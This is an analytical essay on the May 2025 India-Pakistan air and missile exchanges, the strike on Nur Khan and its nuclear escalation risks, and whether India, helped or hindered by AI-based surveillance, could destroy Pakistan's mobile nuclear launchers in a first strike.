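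The cause of the losses is also unclear. Pakistan had Chinese PL-15 air-to-air missiles and HQ-9 ground-based missiles, and Clary does not rule out Indian friendly fire. Pakistani radars tracked 60 Indian aircraft in eight groups, soon joined by another dozen, according to a study by the Swiss institute CHPM quoted in The Week's *Indian pilots deliberately exposed themselves to PAF jets during Op Sindoor* (2026). India had not attacked those radars because it wanted to hit only militant targets and avoid escalation. It may have lost aircraft because of this restraint, and the losses gave its air force a strong reason to attack Pakistan's air defences next.

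### Two nights of drones

India said Pakistan sent drones and missiles against fifteen places on the night of 7–8 May, and more the following night. Pakistan's military denied any such attacks before the final night of the conflict. There is plenty of evidence that Indian air defences were firing, and Indian press reports describe mostly cheap drones that cluttered radar screens and probed for air defence sites.

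On the morning of 8 May, India sent Harpy and Harop drones against Pakistani air defence radars and said it had knocked one out in Lahore. It described this as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". The Pakistani government had told its public that Pakistan had not attacked, so the Indian raid looked unprovoked to them. Even Pakistanis who believed India may have thought that strikes on Lahore and Karachi, their two largest cities, were out of proportion to drones over smaller Indian cities.

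### 10 May, hour by hour

The times below are Pakistan time, half an hour behind India's. They come mostly from Clary and from a Reuters reconstruction, BusinessWorld's *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*. Some differ by several minutes between accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 9:00 pm | US Vice President JD Vance calls Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a "dramatic escalation" |
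| 10 May, after 1:10 am | Missiles attack air bases in Indian Punjab, according to India |
| 2:09 am | A neighbour hears the first explosion at Nur Khan |
| About 5:00 am | Pakistan announces operations against Indian air bases |
| About 7:30 am | Pakistani officials say the prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
| About 8:00 am | Washington says Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
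| 8:45 am | Pakistan's director-general of military operations calls his Indian counterpart on the military hotline and gets no answer |
| About 10:30 am | Pakistan's defence minister says no meeting of the Authority is scheduled |
| 3:00 pm | The two directors-general agree to stop firing at 4:30 pm |
| 4:55 pm | President Donald Trump announces the ceasefire |

Each side says the other escalated first. Pakistan says it attacked only after India had struck its bases. India says it was responding to Pakistani attacks, and that Pakistan went on to hit at least 26 locations. The Indian press reported that a Pakistani ballistic missile was intercepted near the town of Sirsa shortly after midnight Indian time, which would support India's version. Clary thinks neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was".

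Counts of India's targets also differ. Clary lists eleven sites. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, counts nine airfields and three air defence units. The Swiss study, as reported in The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor*, found that the first wave hit seven sites up to 200 kilometres inside Pakistan, five of them air bases, and that a second wave followed at 10 am.

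Satellite images confirm damage at most of the air bases that India named. The missiles cratered runways at Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan and hit large hangars at Sukkur, Bholari and Jacobabad. According to The Wire, the strikes put Sargodha out of action, but images from 11 May already showed repairs there. Jeffrey Lewis, an analyst at the Middlebury Institute, judged that the damage was not enough to disable the bases.

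Pakistan replied with Fatah-I and Fatah-II ballistic missiles and with larger Turkish-made drones than it had used before. It claimed major damage at 15 Indian air bases. India admitted limited damage at four, and Clary found no image that clearly showed more. The drones carry small warheads, so some of their hits could be hard to see from space. The Fatah warheads are large enough to leave visible damage, so most of those missiles probably missed or were intercepted.

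### How the missiles got through

A radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and its transmissions reveal where it is. India exploited this on 8 and 9 May. Pakistan recovered debris from Banshee target drones, which India probably flew as decoys. If the defender switches on a radar to track a decoy, and perhaps fires a missile at it, a Harop drone circling nearby can home in on the radar's signal and dive into the antenna. If the crew switches the radar off to save it, the defender still loses its coverage.

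Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise* describes these raids as a discreet campaign against surveillance radars and missile batteries. India claimed to have destroyed or disabled two radars, and Pakistan admitted only partial damage to equipment and four injured soldiers in one of the attacks. Clary suggests the raids may also have led Pakistani crews to transmit less, which would have helped India even where the drones missed.

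On 10 May India again used decoys and Harops, this time with missiles that its aircraft fired from well inside Indian airspace. The main long-range missiles on both sides had ranges of 250 to 600 kilometres, according to the Swiss study quoted in Deccan Herald's *IAF got air superiority over Pakistan during Operation Sindoor*. Indian pilots could therefore stay much further from the defences that had probably shot down their colleagues three nights earlier.

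Low flight makes such missiles harder to stop. Because the Earth curves, a radar whose antenna stands 10 metres above flat ground cannot detect a missile flying at 50 metres until it is within about 42 kilometres. BrahMos, at nearly three times the speed of sound, would cover that distance in about 45 seconds, and the slower SCALP in about two and a half minutes. In that time the defenders have to detect the missile, track it, decide to fire and hit it.

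An airborne radar can detect low-flying missiles from much further away than a ground-based radar can. India claims to have shot down one of Pakistan's Erieye radar aircraft from almost 300 kilometres with its Russian-made S-400 system. There were also rumours that a missile destroyed an Erieye on the ground at Bholari, but Clary calls the evidence suggestive at best.

Jamming hides real targets from a radar by filling its receiver with noise or false echoes. It often accompanies attacks like this one, but Clary's list of what India reportedly used on 10 May does not include it, and there is too little public evidence to say how much jamming helped.

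The figures for weapons fired and stopped are poor, and most come from governments that wanted to look successful.

| Weapons | Fired or launched | Stopped | Evidence of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian air force weapons, whole conflict | Fewer than 50, according to India | No reliable total | Satellite images show hits at about six airfields |
| Indian drones, 8–9 May | No reliable total | 77 by 9 May, according to Pakistani state media | Pakistan admitted some damaged equipment |
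| Pakistani drones, 7–9 May | Several hundred attacks, according to India; Pakistan denied them | Nearly all, according to India | Almost none visible |
| Pakistani ballistic missiles, mainly 10 May | No reliable total | All, according to some Indian officials | None clearly visible |

Air Marshal Narmdeshwar Tiwari, the air force's vice chief, gave the figure of fewer than 50 weapons in NDTV's *Less Than 50 Weapons Fired By IAF To End Conflict* (2025). If the figure is right, and if it covers the eleven sites of 10 May as well as Muridke and Bahawalpur, the air force used fewer than four weapons per site on average. An air force can attack with so few weapons only if it expects most of them to arrive and to land close to their aim points.

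This evidence is not enough to calculate an interception rate. BrahMos and SCALP debris in Pakistan may come from missiles that failed or were shot down, but missiles that hit their targets also leave debris. No released image shows damage at Rafiqui air base, which Pakistan says it defended successfully. Indian missiles clearly penetrated Pakistan's defences well on 10 May, but nobody outside the two militaries can say whether 60 or 95 per cent got through.

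There is no evidence that AI was decisive in the strikes. Runways and hangars do not move, and anyone with satellite images can measure their coordinates, so the targets were relatively easy to identify. A Harop needs a receiver that recognises radar signals, which engineers can build without machine learning. Clary and Sood explain the raid through decoys, drones and long-range missiles, and neither credits AI. India may have used machine learning to plan routes or sort intelligence, but nothing publicly known about the raid required it.

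### The strike on Nur Khan

Nur Khan is in the garrison city of Rawalpindi, a 20-minute drive from the capital, Islamabad. It shares the Chaklala military cantonment with the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Clary puts the division's offices more than a kilometre from the base, and Reuters puts them just over a mile (about 1.6 kilometres) away. The National Command Authority is a committee of leaders, so when some accounts say that India struck next to it, they mean the Strategic Plans Division.

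At least two missiles and several drones attacked the base, according to a neighbour and two Pakistani security officials. One of the officials, who visited the next day, said the attack had destroyed two roofs and hit the hangar of a refuelling aircraft, which was in the air at the time. A senior Indian officer said India had hit an operations command centre. Neither account includes a hit on nuclear weapons or on the people who plan their use.

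At that distance, an accurate missile aimed at a hangar is very unlikely to hit the nuclear planners by mistake, but the strike showed that India could hit them deliberately.

India clearly wanted Pakistan to notice the location. Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, paused while describing the strike to reporters and said, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad." *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), a study by the British research group BASIC, presents the views of 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials. One former Indian officer said that the strike's closeness to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Other former officers insisted that India had not meant to threaten nuclear facilities.

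McClafferty treats the strike on Nur Khan as deliberate escalation that also carried the crisis's most serious risk of inadvertent escalation. She takes her categories from a 2008 RAND study. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a line that it expects its rival to care about. In inadvertent escalation, it does not realise that it is crossing one. Accidental escalation starts with an unintended event, such as a technical fault or a stray missile.

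The political scientist Barry Posen developed the idea of inadvertent escalation during the last decade of the Cold War. He worried that a conventional campaign in Europe could damage Soviet nuclear forces, or the radars and headquarters they relied on, even if NATO did not intend to start a nuclear war. Soviet leaders would see their ability to retaliate shrinking and would not know whether this was a side effect or the purpose of the campaign. Threats do little to prevent such escalation, because the attacker does not think it is doing anything that calls for a nuclear response.

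The strike on Nur Khan fits much of this description. By 2:15 am on 10 May, Indian drones had been attacking Pakistan's radars for two days. Missiles had just hit the base, which is in the same city as the army's headquarters and close to the nuclear planners. Some of that night's missiles were BrahMos, which Pakistan believes can carry nuclear warheads, although India says they are conventional. All of this was consistent with either a punitive raid on air bases or the start of an attempt to cut Pakistan's leaders off from their nuclear forces, and Pakistani officers could not have told which it was until they saw what India did next. In Schelling's terms, the strike could have raised both q, Pakistan's estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack, and S, the loss it would expect if it waited for one.

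As far as is known, Pakistan responded only with conventional weapons, firing missiles and drones at Indian bases. It also called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but denied three hours later that any meeting was scheduled, and agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon. Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar told Reuters that the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate", but that foreign alarm about nuclear weapons was overblown. Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani nuclear scholar, writes in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* that neither country signalled a higher nuclear alert.

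The announcement of the meeting may have been aimed at Washington. Michael Kugelman, an analyst of South Asia, told Reuters that it could have been an indirect request for mediation. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared further attacks on its command system. If those reports are accurate, the misreading Posen predicts began, but it led to no publicly known nuclear step.

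The drone raid on Lahore is a better example of actual inadvertent escalation, though at a much lower level. India thought it was matching Pakistan's attack, but many Pakistanis saw the raid as a new and larger attack.

According to McClafferty, India also hit other bases that host nuclear-capable aircraft or lie near them. Kristensen and Korda warned about this kind of attack. A 1988 agreement forbids India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear installations, and both sides appear to have kept to it. But it covers only the sites they declare and does little to protect air bases that handle both conventional and nuclear missions.

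### Why Washington stepped in

On 8 May Vance said publicly that the war was "fundamentally none of our business", but the next day he called Modi. The New York Times reported that officials in Washington feared Pakistan would see the Nur Khan strike as a threat to its nuclear command. This fear may explain why American diplomacy became more urgent on 10 May, but not Vance's call, which came about five hours before the strike.

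Sood partly attributes the American change of mind to reports that Pakistan was scheduling a meeting of the National Command Authority, but those reports came on the morning of 10 May, also after the call. McClafferty cites a Wall Street Journal report that the United States had received intelligence of an Indian BrahMos launch. But India had already used BrahMos on 7 May, so a launch alone would not have been new. Clary considers two other possibilities, that American intelligence detected Pakistan preparing conventional ballistic missiles or a change in its nuclear readiness. The evidence is not enough to establish which, if either, is correct.

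According to a source who spoke to Reuters, Vance outlined a way to de-escalate that American officials thought Pakistan would accept. Modi was noncommittal and said India would answer any Pakistani escalation with greater force. Rubio then spent the night on the phone. Dar recalled that Rubio told him India was ready to stop, and that he replied Pakistan would stop if India did. An Indian official said Rubio told India that Pakistan was willing to stop.

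Both governments later gave accounts of the ceasefire that suited them. India said that Pakistan had asked for it through the military hotline and that the two countries had settled it between themselves. Pakistan thanked Washington and said India had asked for a call first, after the Indian strikes of 7 May. India's director-general of military operations agrees that he tried to reach Pakistan that day, but says he wanted to explain the strikes. The two accounts of the calls are therefore fairly easy to reconcile, though the governments draw opposite conclusions from them.

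### Fabricated audio, video and images

False reports spread widely during the crisis. McClafferty cites fabricated clips in which Indian officials apologised to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders conceded defeat. Indian television channels reported an attack on Karachi that had not happened. Social media users claimed that India had hit a suspected nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills near Sargodha and caused a radiation leak. One of the videos used to support this claim dated from 2015, and India's air force denied hitting the site.

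*The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, reports a more dangerous fake, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which it says circulated on 10 May along with false satellite images of destroyed airfields. The paper gives no source for this, and the other accounts of the crisis do not mention the audio, so the claim needs better evidence before anyone relies on it.

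There is no public evidence that an official on either side acted on a fabricated clip or image, with one possible exception. Shishir Gupta, an Indian journalist close to the Modi government, reported that Pakistan's military used the hotline on the morning of 10 May to raise fears of an imminent attack on Karachi's port. Clary is unsure about the details of the call, and the basis for the fears is unknown. They could have come from false reports or from the Indian navy's presence in the western Indian Ocean.

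Statements by officials probably did more harm than the deepfakes. Pakistan's denial of its drone attacks made India's response look like aggression. At 1:45 am on 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that all landed in Indian Punjab. Clary found no evidence for this claim. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext to fire its own missiles, or may have misread signs of the real Indian attack that was about to begin.

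### Whether precision kept the war short

Some Indian officers see the war as a success for precise force. Tiwari said that clear objectives are the key to ending a war, and that fewer than 50 weapons were enough. India could hit hangars and runways without destroying the districts around them, so Pakistan had less damage to avenge. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, thinks leaders in both countries contained the escalation rather well and were more restrained in their nuclear signalling than Western commentators tend to recognise.

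The casualties give this view some support. Clary estimates that fewer than 200 people died in the whole conflict. More than 50 of them, and plausibly the majority, died in the shelling along the Line of Control in Kashmir, where both armies mostly used older, less precise weapons. The long-range strikes drew far more attention but may well have killed fewer people.

Precision is a less convincing explanation for why the fighting stopped. Rubio appears to have secured Munir's agreement to pursue a ceasefire by about 8 am or soon after, before Pakistan could have properly assessed what its own missiles had hit. Pakistan's leaders may have felt they had done enough simply by firing them. India had the weapons to continue after its most successful night, but apparently decided that further strikes were not worth the cost and danger.

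Precise weapons also made deeper strikes possible. In 2016 India sent raiding parties a short way across the Line of Control, and in 2019 its aircraft bombed a single site near Balakot. By 10 May 2025 it was firing missiles at air bases across Pakistan, including one in Rawalpindi, beside the capital. No Indian government could have presented a raid on Rawalpindi with unguided bombs as "calibrated", but accurate missiles gave leaders under public pressure an option they could plausibly describe as limited. Accuracy was not the only cause, and Sood also points to Modi's wish to look stronger than his predecessors.

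Luck played a part too. Homes surround Nur Khan, and one missile with faulty guidance could have killed dozens of families. The refuelling aircraft happened to be in the air. Clary told Reuters that the outcome should not give anyone confidence, comparing it to surviving one round of Russian roulette.

Both countries seem to have become more confident anyway. Modi announced a "new normal" in which India would strike after any terrorist attack and ignore "nuclear blackmail". Pakistan's government says its own strikes disproved this and restored deterrence. Akhtar argues that India and Pakistan have almost no room to fight and contain a conflict once either has crossed the other's thresholds. McClafferty's Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about who had won, but several worried, as one put it, that the next crisis "will start from where [India and Pakistan] left it on May 10th."

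Precision probably limited the damage in May 2025, but it also made it easier for India to choose targets that Pakistan could have misread. Outside mediation seems to have done more to end the crisis. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, notes that despite the new weapons, the crisis ended in the familiar way, with the United States brokering a ceasefire. Sood doubts that India and Pakistan can easily find a way out on their own and asks whether outsiders will be as ready to provide one next time. The United States did not get seriously involved until the third day in 2025, and with the missile forces both countries have built since, the next crisis could reach the same point sooner.

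## Whether India could destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces in a first strike

Pakistan's land-based nuclear missiles are harder to target than the runways and hangars India hit in May 2025, because they sit on large trucks that can leave their garrisons and hide. To disarm Pakistan, India would have to find nearly all of those trucks at about the same time, and also destroy the nuclear-capable aircraft and the warheads in storage. Strategists call an attack that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons a "splendid first strike". The researcher Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the attacker would have to locate every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers.

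India almost certainly cannot destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces in a first strike today. Scholars disagree about whether it has been preparing to do so and about how much AI could improve its chances.

### Why India might want the option

The best-known argument that India was moving in this direction is *India's Counterforce Temptations*, which Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang published in International Security in the winter of 2018–19. The paper starts from a weakness in India's doctrine. India promises massive retaliation if Pakistan uses even one small nuclear weapon against Indian troops, but many analysts doubt that an Indian prime minister would kill millions of civilians in response to a battlefield weapon fired at soldiers on Pakistani soil. If India instead answered with only one or two weapons, Pakistan could use its longer-range missiles to destroy Indian cities.

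Destroying those longer-range missiles would offer India a way out and free its larger army to punish Pakistan for terrorist attacks. Fear of nuclear escalation prevented India from doing so after the Mumbai attack of 2008.

Such a plan could begin as retaliation and turn into pre-emption. If Pakistan expects India to attack its long-range missiles as soon as a nuclear war starts, it has a reason to fire them all at the outset. If India expects Pakistan to do so, it has a reason to attack first. Clary and Narang thought this might explain some puzzling statements by retired officials. Lieutenant General B.S. Nagal, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, wrote in 2019 that first use could make sense against an unstable adversary. He added that India would need to detect and track the adversary's nuclear weapons in real time, day and night and in all weather. Shivshankar Menon, a former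 national security adviser, said that Indian doctrine had "far greater flexibility than it gets credit for".

Clary and Narang also cited changes in India's equipment and readiness. In 2003 India's best imaging satellites had a resolution of 5.8 metres, enough to find a hangar but not a truck. By 2018 the best had a resolution of 0.65 metres, and India also had two radar satellites and Israeli Heron drones with a range of 1,000 kilometres. It had added accurate cruise missiles and new ballistic missiles, and was keeping some of its nuclear weapons closer to readiness. Clary and Narang argued that a country that planned only to retaliate against cities would not need such precision.

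In a policy brief on their research, Clary and Narang (2019) judged India to be "far from" able to carry out a successful first strike on Pakistan's nuclear forces. But they thought that merely pursuing the option would encourage an arms race and give both sides reasons to strike first.

### Why the evidence may be thin

Rajesh Rajagopalan (2020), in *India and Counterforce*, replied that retired officials' calls for a new doctrine are, if anything, evidence that the old one still stands. Menon had strongly defended no first use, saying in 2016 that he had yet to hear a credible scenario in which India would need to use nuclear weapons first. He also said the government had reviewed the policy three times since 2003 and kept it each time. Rajagopalan counted at least 20 official restatements of the pledge within about a decade.

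He also had other explanations for the equipment. India brought forward the launch of one radar satellite, RISAT-2, after the Mumbai attack because it wanted to watch militants. The accurate missiles could reflect the ambitions of India's defence scientists, who gain prestige from advanced technology whether or not the armed forces have asked for it. Narang himself had made this argument in earlier work.

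Rajagopalan's strongest argument was that India had too few missiles for a disarming first strike. He counted all of Pakistan's medium-range missiles and half of its short-range ones as targets, which gave 77 targets by one public estimate and 45 by another. If India fired two missiles at each target and held back 20 for China, it would need 174 missiles by the first estimate and 110 by the second. At the time, it had between 54 and 60, including short-range ones. If India had been planning to disarm Pakistan, it would surely have been building more.

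Clary and Narang had anticipated part of this reply. They suggested that India need not change its stated doctrine, because officials might regard a strike on warning of an imminent Pakistani launch as compatible with no first use. A problem with this argument is that no official denial could count against it. But Rajagopalan set a very high standard of proof. Without an official announcement, he wanted a former official to acknowledge clearly that the real doctrine differed from the published one, so a secret change could go unproven for decades.

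Rajagopalan is more convincing about India's intentions, but Clary and Narang are more convincing about how Pakistan will react, because Pakistan's planners have to prepare for what a future Indian government could do with its forces.

Rajagopalan noted during the exchange that India had fewer warheads than Pakistan. SIPRI now estimates that India has more, but only by a ratio of about 1.1 to 1, and India still has to reserve some for China.

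Both sides of the debate can cite the fighting of May 2025. India showed that it could hit fixed targets deep inside Pakistan and that its leaders were willing to order such strikes, even on bases with nuclear-capable aircraft. But there is no public evidence that India tracked or attacked a nuclear missile launcher. Much of the argument since then has been about the strike on Nur Khan and the danger to Pakistan's nuclear command. The command has offices at known addresses, so that argument has little bearing on whether India could find mobile weapons.

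### Hitting a target that stays still

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Lieber and Press argued that technology was making nuclear forces everywhere easier to destroy. States have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening them in silos and bunkers, hiding them, and building many of them. Lieber and Press argued that accurate missiles were defeating hardening, better sensors were defeating concealment, and arsenal cuts since the Cold War had left fewer weapons to destroy. They gave an example in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*: a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

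A simple formula shows why accuracy matters so much against fixed targets. If a weapon destroys anything within its lethal radius, and its impacts scatter evenly around the aim point, the chance that one working weapon destroys the target is

P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/CEP)²).

A weapon with a lethal radius of 100 metres and a CEP of 200 metres has a 16 per cent chance of destroying its target. The chance rises to 50 per cent at a CEP of 100 metres and to 94 per cent at 50 metres. Halving the CEP has the same effect as doubling the lethal radius, which for blast damage takes roughly eight times the explosive yield. If American warheads had otherwise stayed the same, a rise in their chance of destroying a target from 9 to 90 per cent would mean that their CEP had shrunk to about a fifth of what it was.

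If one weapon in ten fails to work, a single weapon with a CEP of 50 metres has about an 84 per cent chance of destroying its target. Firing two raises the chance to 98 per cent if their failures are independent, which is why planners favour Rajagopalan's ratio of two missiles per target.

The physicists Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, who replied to Lieber and Press by letter, accepted the point about silos but thought it mattered little, because only the United States and Russia then kept a large share of their weapons in silos. They also objected that Lieber and Press had listed sensor advances that help the searcher without comparing them with what the hider could do. Alvin Saperstein, who also replied by letter, concentrated on submarines, as did *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), which found no valid technical basis for the claim about American missile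 submarines.

In their reply to Saperstein and others, Lieber and Press pointed out that many countries keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and run their forces from hardened command posts. They agreed that countermeasures can work, but expected rich countries to manage them better than poor ones. This part of their argument should worry Pakistan most, because its arsenal is small, its budget is tight, and its missiles are fixed targets until they leave their garrisons. But India has nothing comparable to the American satellite fleet.

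### Sixty launchers that can move

Missile accuracy helps much less against a moving launcher. Suppose an Indian satellite detects a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour. Staff need five minutes to identify it and get permission to fire, and the missile takes another ten minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the satellite detected it, an area of about 314 square kilometres.

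A nuclear warhead that destroys any launcher within 2 kilometres covers about 12.6 square kilometres. India would need at least 25 of them to cover the whole area where the launcher could be, even with no gaps or overlaps. With conventional missiles that have a lethal radius of 100 metres, it would need at least 10,000. Roads and terrain would limit where the launcher could go, so the real numbers would be lower, but cutting the CEP from 50 metres to 5 would hardly change them. Clary and Narang thought India would have to use nuclear weapons in a disarming strike, partly because it would need a large blast to make up for not knowing exactly where the launchers were.

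Suppose Pakistan has 60 mobile launchers, an invented but plausible number, and India has the same chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 60 is that probability raised to the 60th power.

| Chance of finding and destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 4.6% |
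| 0.99 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.999 | 0.06 | 94% |

A system that works 90 per cent of the time would leave six launchers to fire back, and even at 99 per cent India would have a 45 per cent chance of facing at least one. Clary and Narang thought that about five surviving strategic missiles would normally deter any reasonable Indian leader, unless India also had defences that could intercept them. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes optimists who go further and argue that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. The optimists are probably right about calm leaders weighing victory in a border war against the risk of losing Delhi, but they may be wrong about leaders who think an attack is coming anyway.

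India could make up for missiles that miss by firing more of them, but it would need better surveillance to destroy launchers it has not found. If India locates 90 per cent of the launchers and fires one missile at each, with a 94 per cent chance of hitting, about nine survive on average. Firing a second missile at each target reduces this to six, and further missiles would not help because India does not know where the remaining launchers are. If India instead locates 99 per cent and fires two missiles at each, fewer than one survives on average.

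The table assumes that errors are independent, which is unrealistic because Indian planners would use the same satellites and software against every launcher, and Pakistan would probably hide them all in similar ways. For example, India might have a 98 per cent chance of destroying each launcher in four crises out of five, but only a 58 per cent chance in the fifth because Pakistan has changed its habits. The average would still be 90 per cent, but the chance of destroying every launcher would be about 24 per cent, roughly a hundred times the figure in the table. There would also be a one-in-five chance that about 25 launchers survive.

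Assuming that the outcomes against different targets are independent therefore makes a perfect strike look almost impossible and a disastrous one even less likely. An optimistic Indian planner could notice that this assumption understates the chance of a perfect strike but overlook that it also understates the chance of a disastrous one. Tests might not expose the problem, since they would measure how the software performs against Pakistan's peacetime habits.

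The United States Air Force has already had a small-scale failure of this kind, which Fetter and Sankaran (2024) describe in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. An experimental program recognised missiles well in data from an oblique angle, but when tested on a near-vertical view of several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent success. With the same gap between reported and real performance, an Indian commander attacking 60 launchers would expect six to survive, when the actual number would be 45.

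### What India can see

A disarming strike would need almost continuous surveillance of its targets, and satellites are bad at this. Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that on average about 30 per cent of hours over land are usable. They found that four American submarine and bomber bases would all be visible at once for less than 1 per cent of the year.

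No reliable public figure exists for how often India can photograph a given place in Pakistan. India has few imaging satellites of its own, but it can also buy commercial images. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites with half-metre resolution, and together they pass over a target about six times a day on average. If only 30 per cent of those passes are usable, India gets about two good pictures a day. Even if all six were usable and evenly spaced, a launcher could drive 160 kilometres between them.

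Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but a country needs a lot of them. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers could image a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Reaching 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites.

India had two radar imaging satellites in 2018. On a scaled-down version of the American estimate, two satellites would give India roughly half an hour to an hour of coverage a day, and ten would still leave the area unwatched at least 80 per cent of the time. Both figures probably overstate India's coverage, because the American study assumed very powerful radars. Pakistan's smaller size would not increase coverage much, because a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time over other parts of the world.

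India is trying to close this gap. In October 2024 its government approved a programme of 52 more surveillance satellites. On 18 May 2025, eight days after the ceasefire with Pakistan, a rocket failure destroyed a new Indian radar satellite, EOS-09. Even if all 52 satellites work as planned, they would give India frequent but not continuous coverage of Pakistan.

Drones can stay over one place for much longer. Clary and Narang describe how a single Indian drone might loiter near a suspected storage site with a radar that detects moving vehicles. When a truck leaves, the radar could follow it and switch modes to take a detailed image of the moving truck. Pakistan could put anti-aircraft missiles around the site, but the missiles might reveal that the site was important.

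India would need to learn where Pakistan's launchers go before a war, though, when it cannot openly fly drones over Pakistani territory. Once fighting starts, Pakistan would try to shoot the drones down. Even if it shot down far fewer in May 2025 than it claimed, slow surveillance drones probably could not circle for days over every possible hiding place.

### How AI could help the searcher

As the number of sensors grows, they produce more images than human analysts can examine. Software can check all of them and flag the few that might show a launcher. The US military has trained algorithms to search satellite images for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a missile, according to Fetter and Sankaran.

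AI can also learn how launchers usually move. A launcher weighs dozens of tonnes and cannot use every bridge or track. It usually travels with fuel trucks, guards and communications vehicles, and its crew may return to the same training areas. Three-metre satellite images, which are too coarse to identify a launcher, can still show whether the support vehicles have left a base. If software learns that these vehicles usually leave six hours before the launchers, India gains six hours of warning.

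Software may help most by deciding where to look next. After a satellite loses track of a launcher, software can work out which roads the launcher could have reached, rank possible hiding places by likelihood, and direct the next satellite or drone to the top ones. In the earlier example, cutting the search area to a tenth of its size would reduce the minimum number of nuclear warheads needed from 25 to three.

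Govind Pimpale (2026) thinks in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could also make radar satellites much cheaper. He expects AI to automate most of the engineering and paperwork behind military hardware and cut its cost by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford vast fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices.

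Pimpale's own figures suggest that the savings might be smaller. At the two rocket companies he examined, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales took another 21 to 22 per cent. Removing both would cut costs by about 50 to 70 per cent. To get a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to make production far cheaper, which he expects but cannot yet show. He is also writing about great powers. In South Asia, China is the country most likely to build such a fleet. India might then buy more satellites to keep up, and Pakistan would have to assume that those satellites were also watching its launchers.

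### How AI could help the hider

*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American research institute FPRI, treats mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve together. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Their crews thought they had destroyed about 80 launchers, but they probably destroyed none. They had mostly hit decoys or ordinary vehicles such as fuel tankers.

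Decoys would still be a cheap defence for Pakistan. If it adds four convincing decoys for each of its 60 launchers, India faces 300 targets. If India has 100 warheads available, each with a 94 per cent chance of a hit, and cannot tell the targets apart, it would destroy about 19 real launchers and leave 41. Buying more warheads would be a poor response, because a dummy truck costs Pakistan far less than a nuclear missile costs India.

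Pakistan could also disguise its launchers as ordinary lorries. Fetter and Sankaran report that in the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile truck that looked identical to a common semi-trailer. No improvement in image resolution would have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. Generative AI could also produce false radio transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and Pakistan could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one at little expense.

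Researchers can make image-recognition software misclassify an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Pakistan could try to exploit this weakness without a copy of India's program. It could train its own model to recognise launchers and find a pattern of paint or reflectors that fools it, since such patterns often fool other models too. But a pattern that works on a computer screen may fail on a dusty truck photographed by a satellite from an unexpected angle, and one that fools a camera may not affect a radar.

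Poisoning India's training data would take longer to work and be harder to detect. If Pakistani crews know India is watching an exercise, they can drive launchers along routes they would never use in a war, or park them beside a particular kind of fuel truck every time. India's software may learn that the fuel truck is a reliable sign of a launcher. In a crisis, Pakistan could send the fuel trucks one way and the launchers another.

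Developers can now train software to recognise mobile nuclear launchers with far fewer real images, by using synthetic ones and adapting general-purpose vision models. This weakens Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson's argument, in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, that there were too few images to train a reliable recogniser. The lack of realistic testing is a more lasting problem. Pakistan has no reason to reveal its best deceptions in peacetime, so India would have only one chance to discover them, during the first strike itself, when it could not stop to revise its software. In the Gulf War, American engineers had to change the software of the Patriot missile-defence system 11 times before it could cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight.

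Pakistan probably has the advantage at present once its launchers have left their garrisons. India's best chance of destroying them is before then, while they are still in known places, and this incentive to strike early is dangerous in a crisis.

### Conventional missiles against nuclear forces

Retired Vice Admiral Vijay Shankar, another former commander of India's nuclear forces, thought conventional weapons would be enough to limit the damage Pakistan could do. Clary and Narang doubted this, partly because India would need so many of these weapons. Carr and MacDonald were also sceptical of Lieber and Press's broader claim that conventional weapons can destroy most types of nuclear targets.

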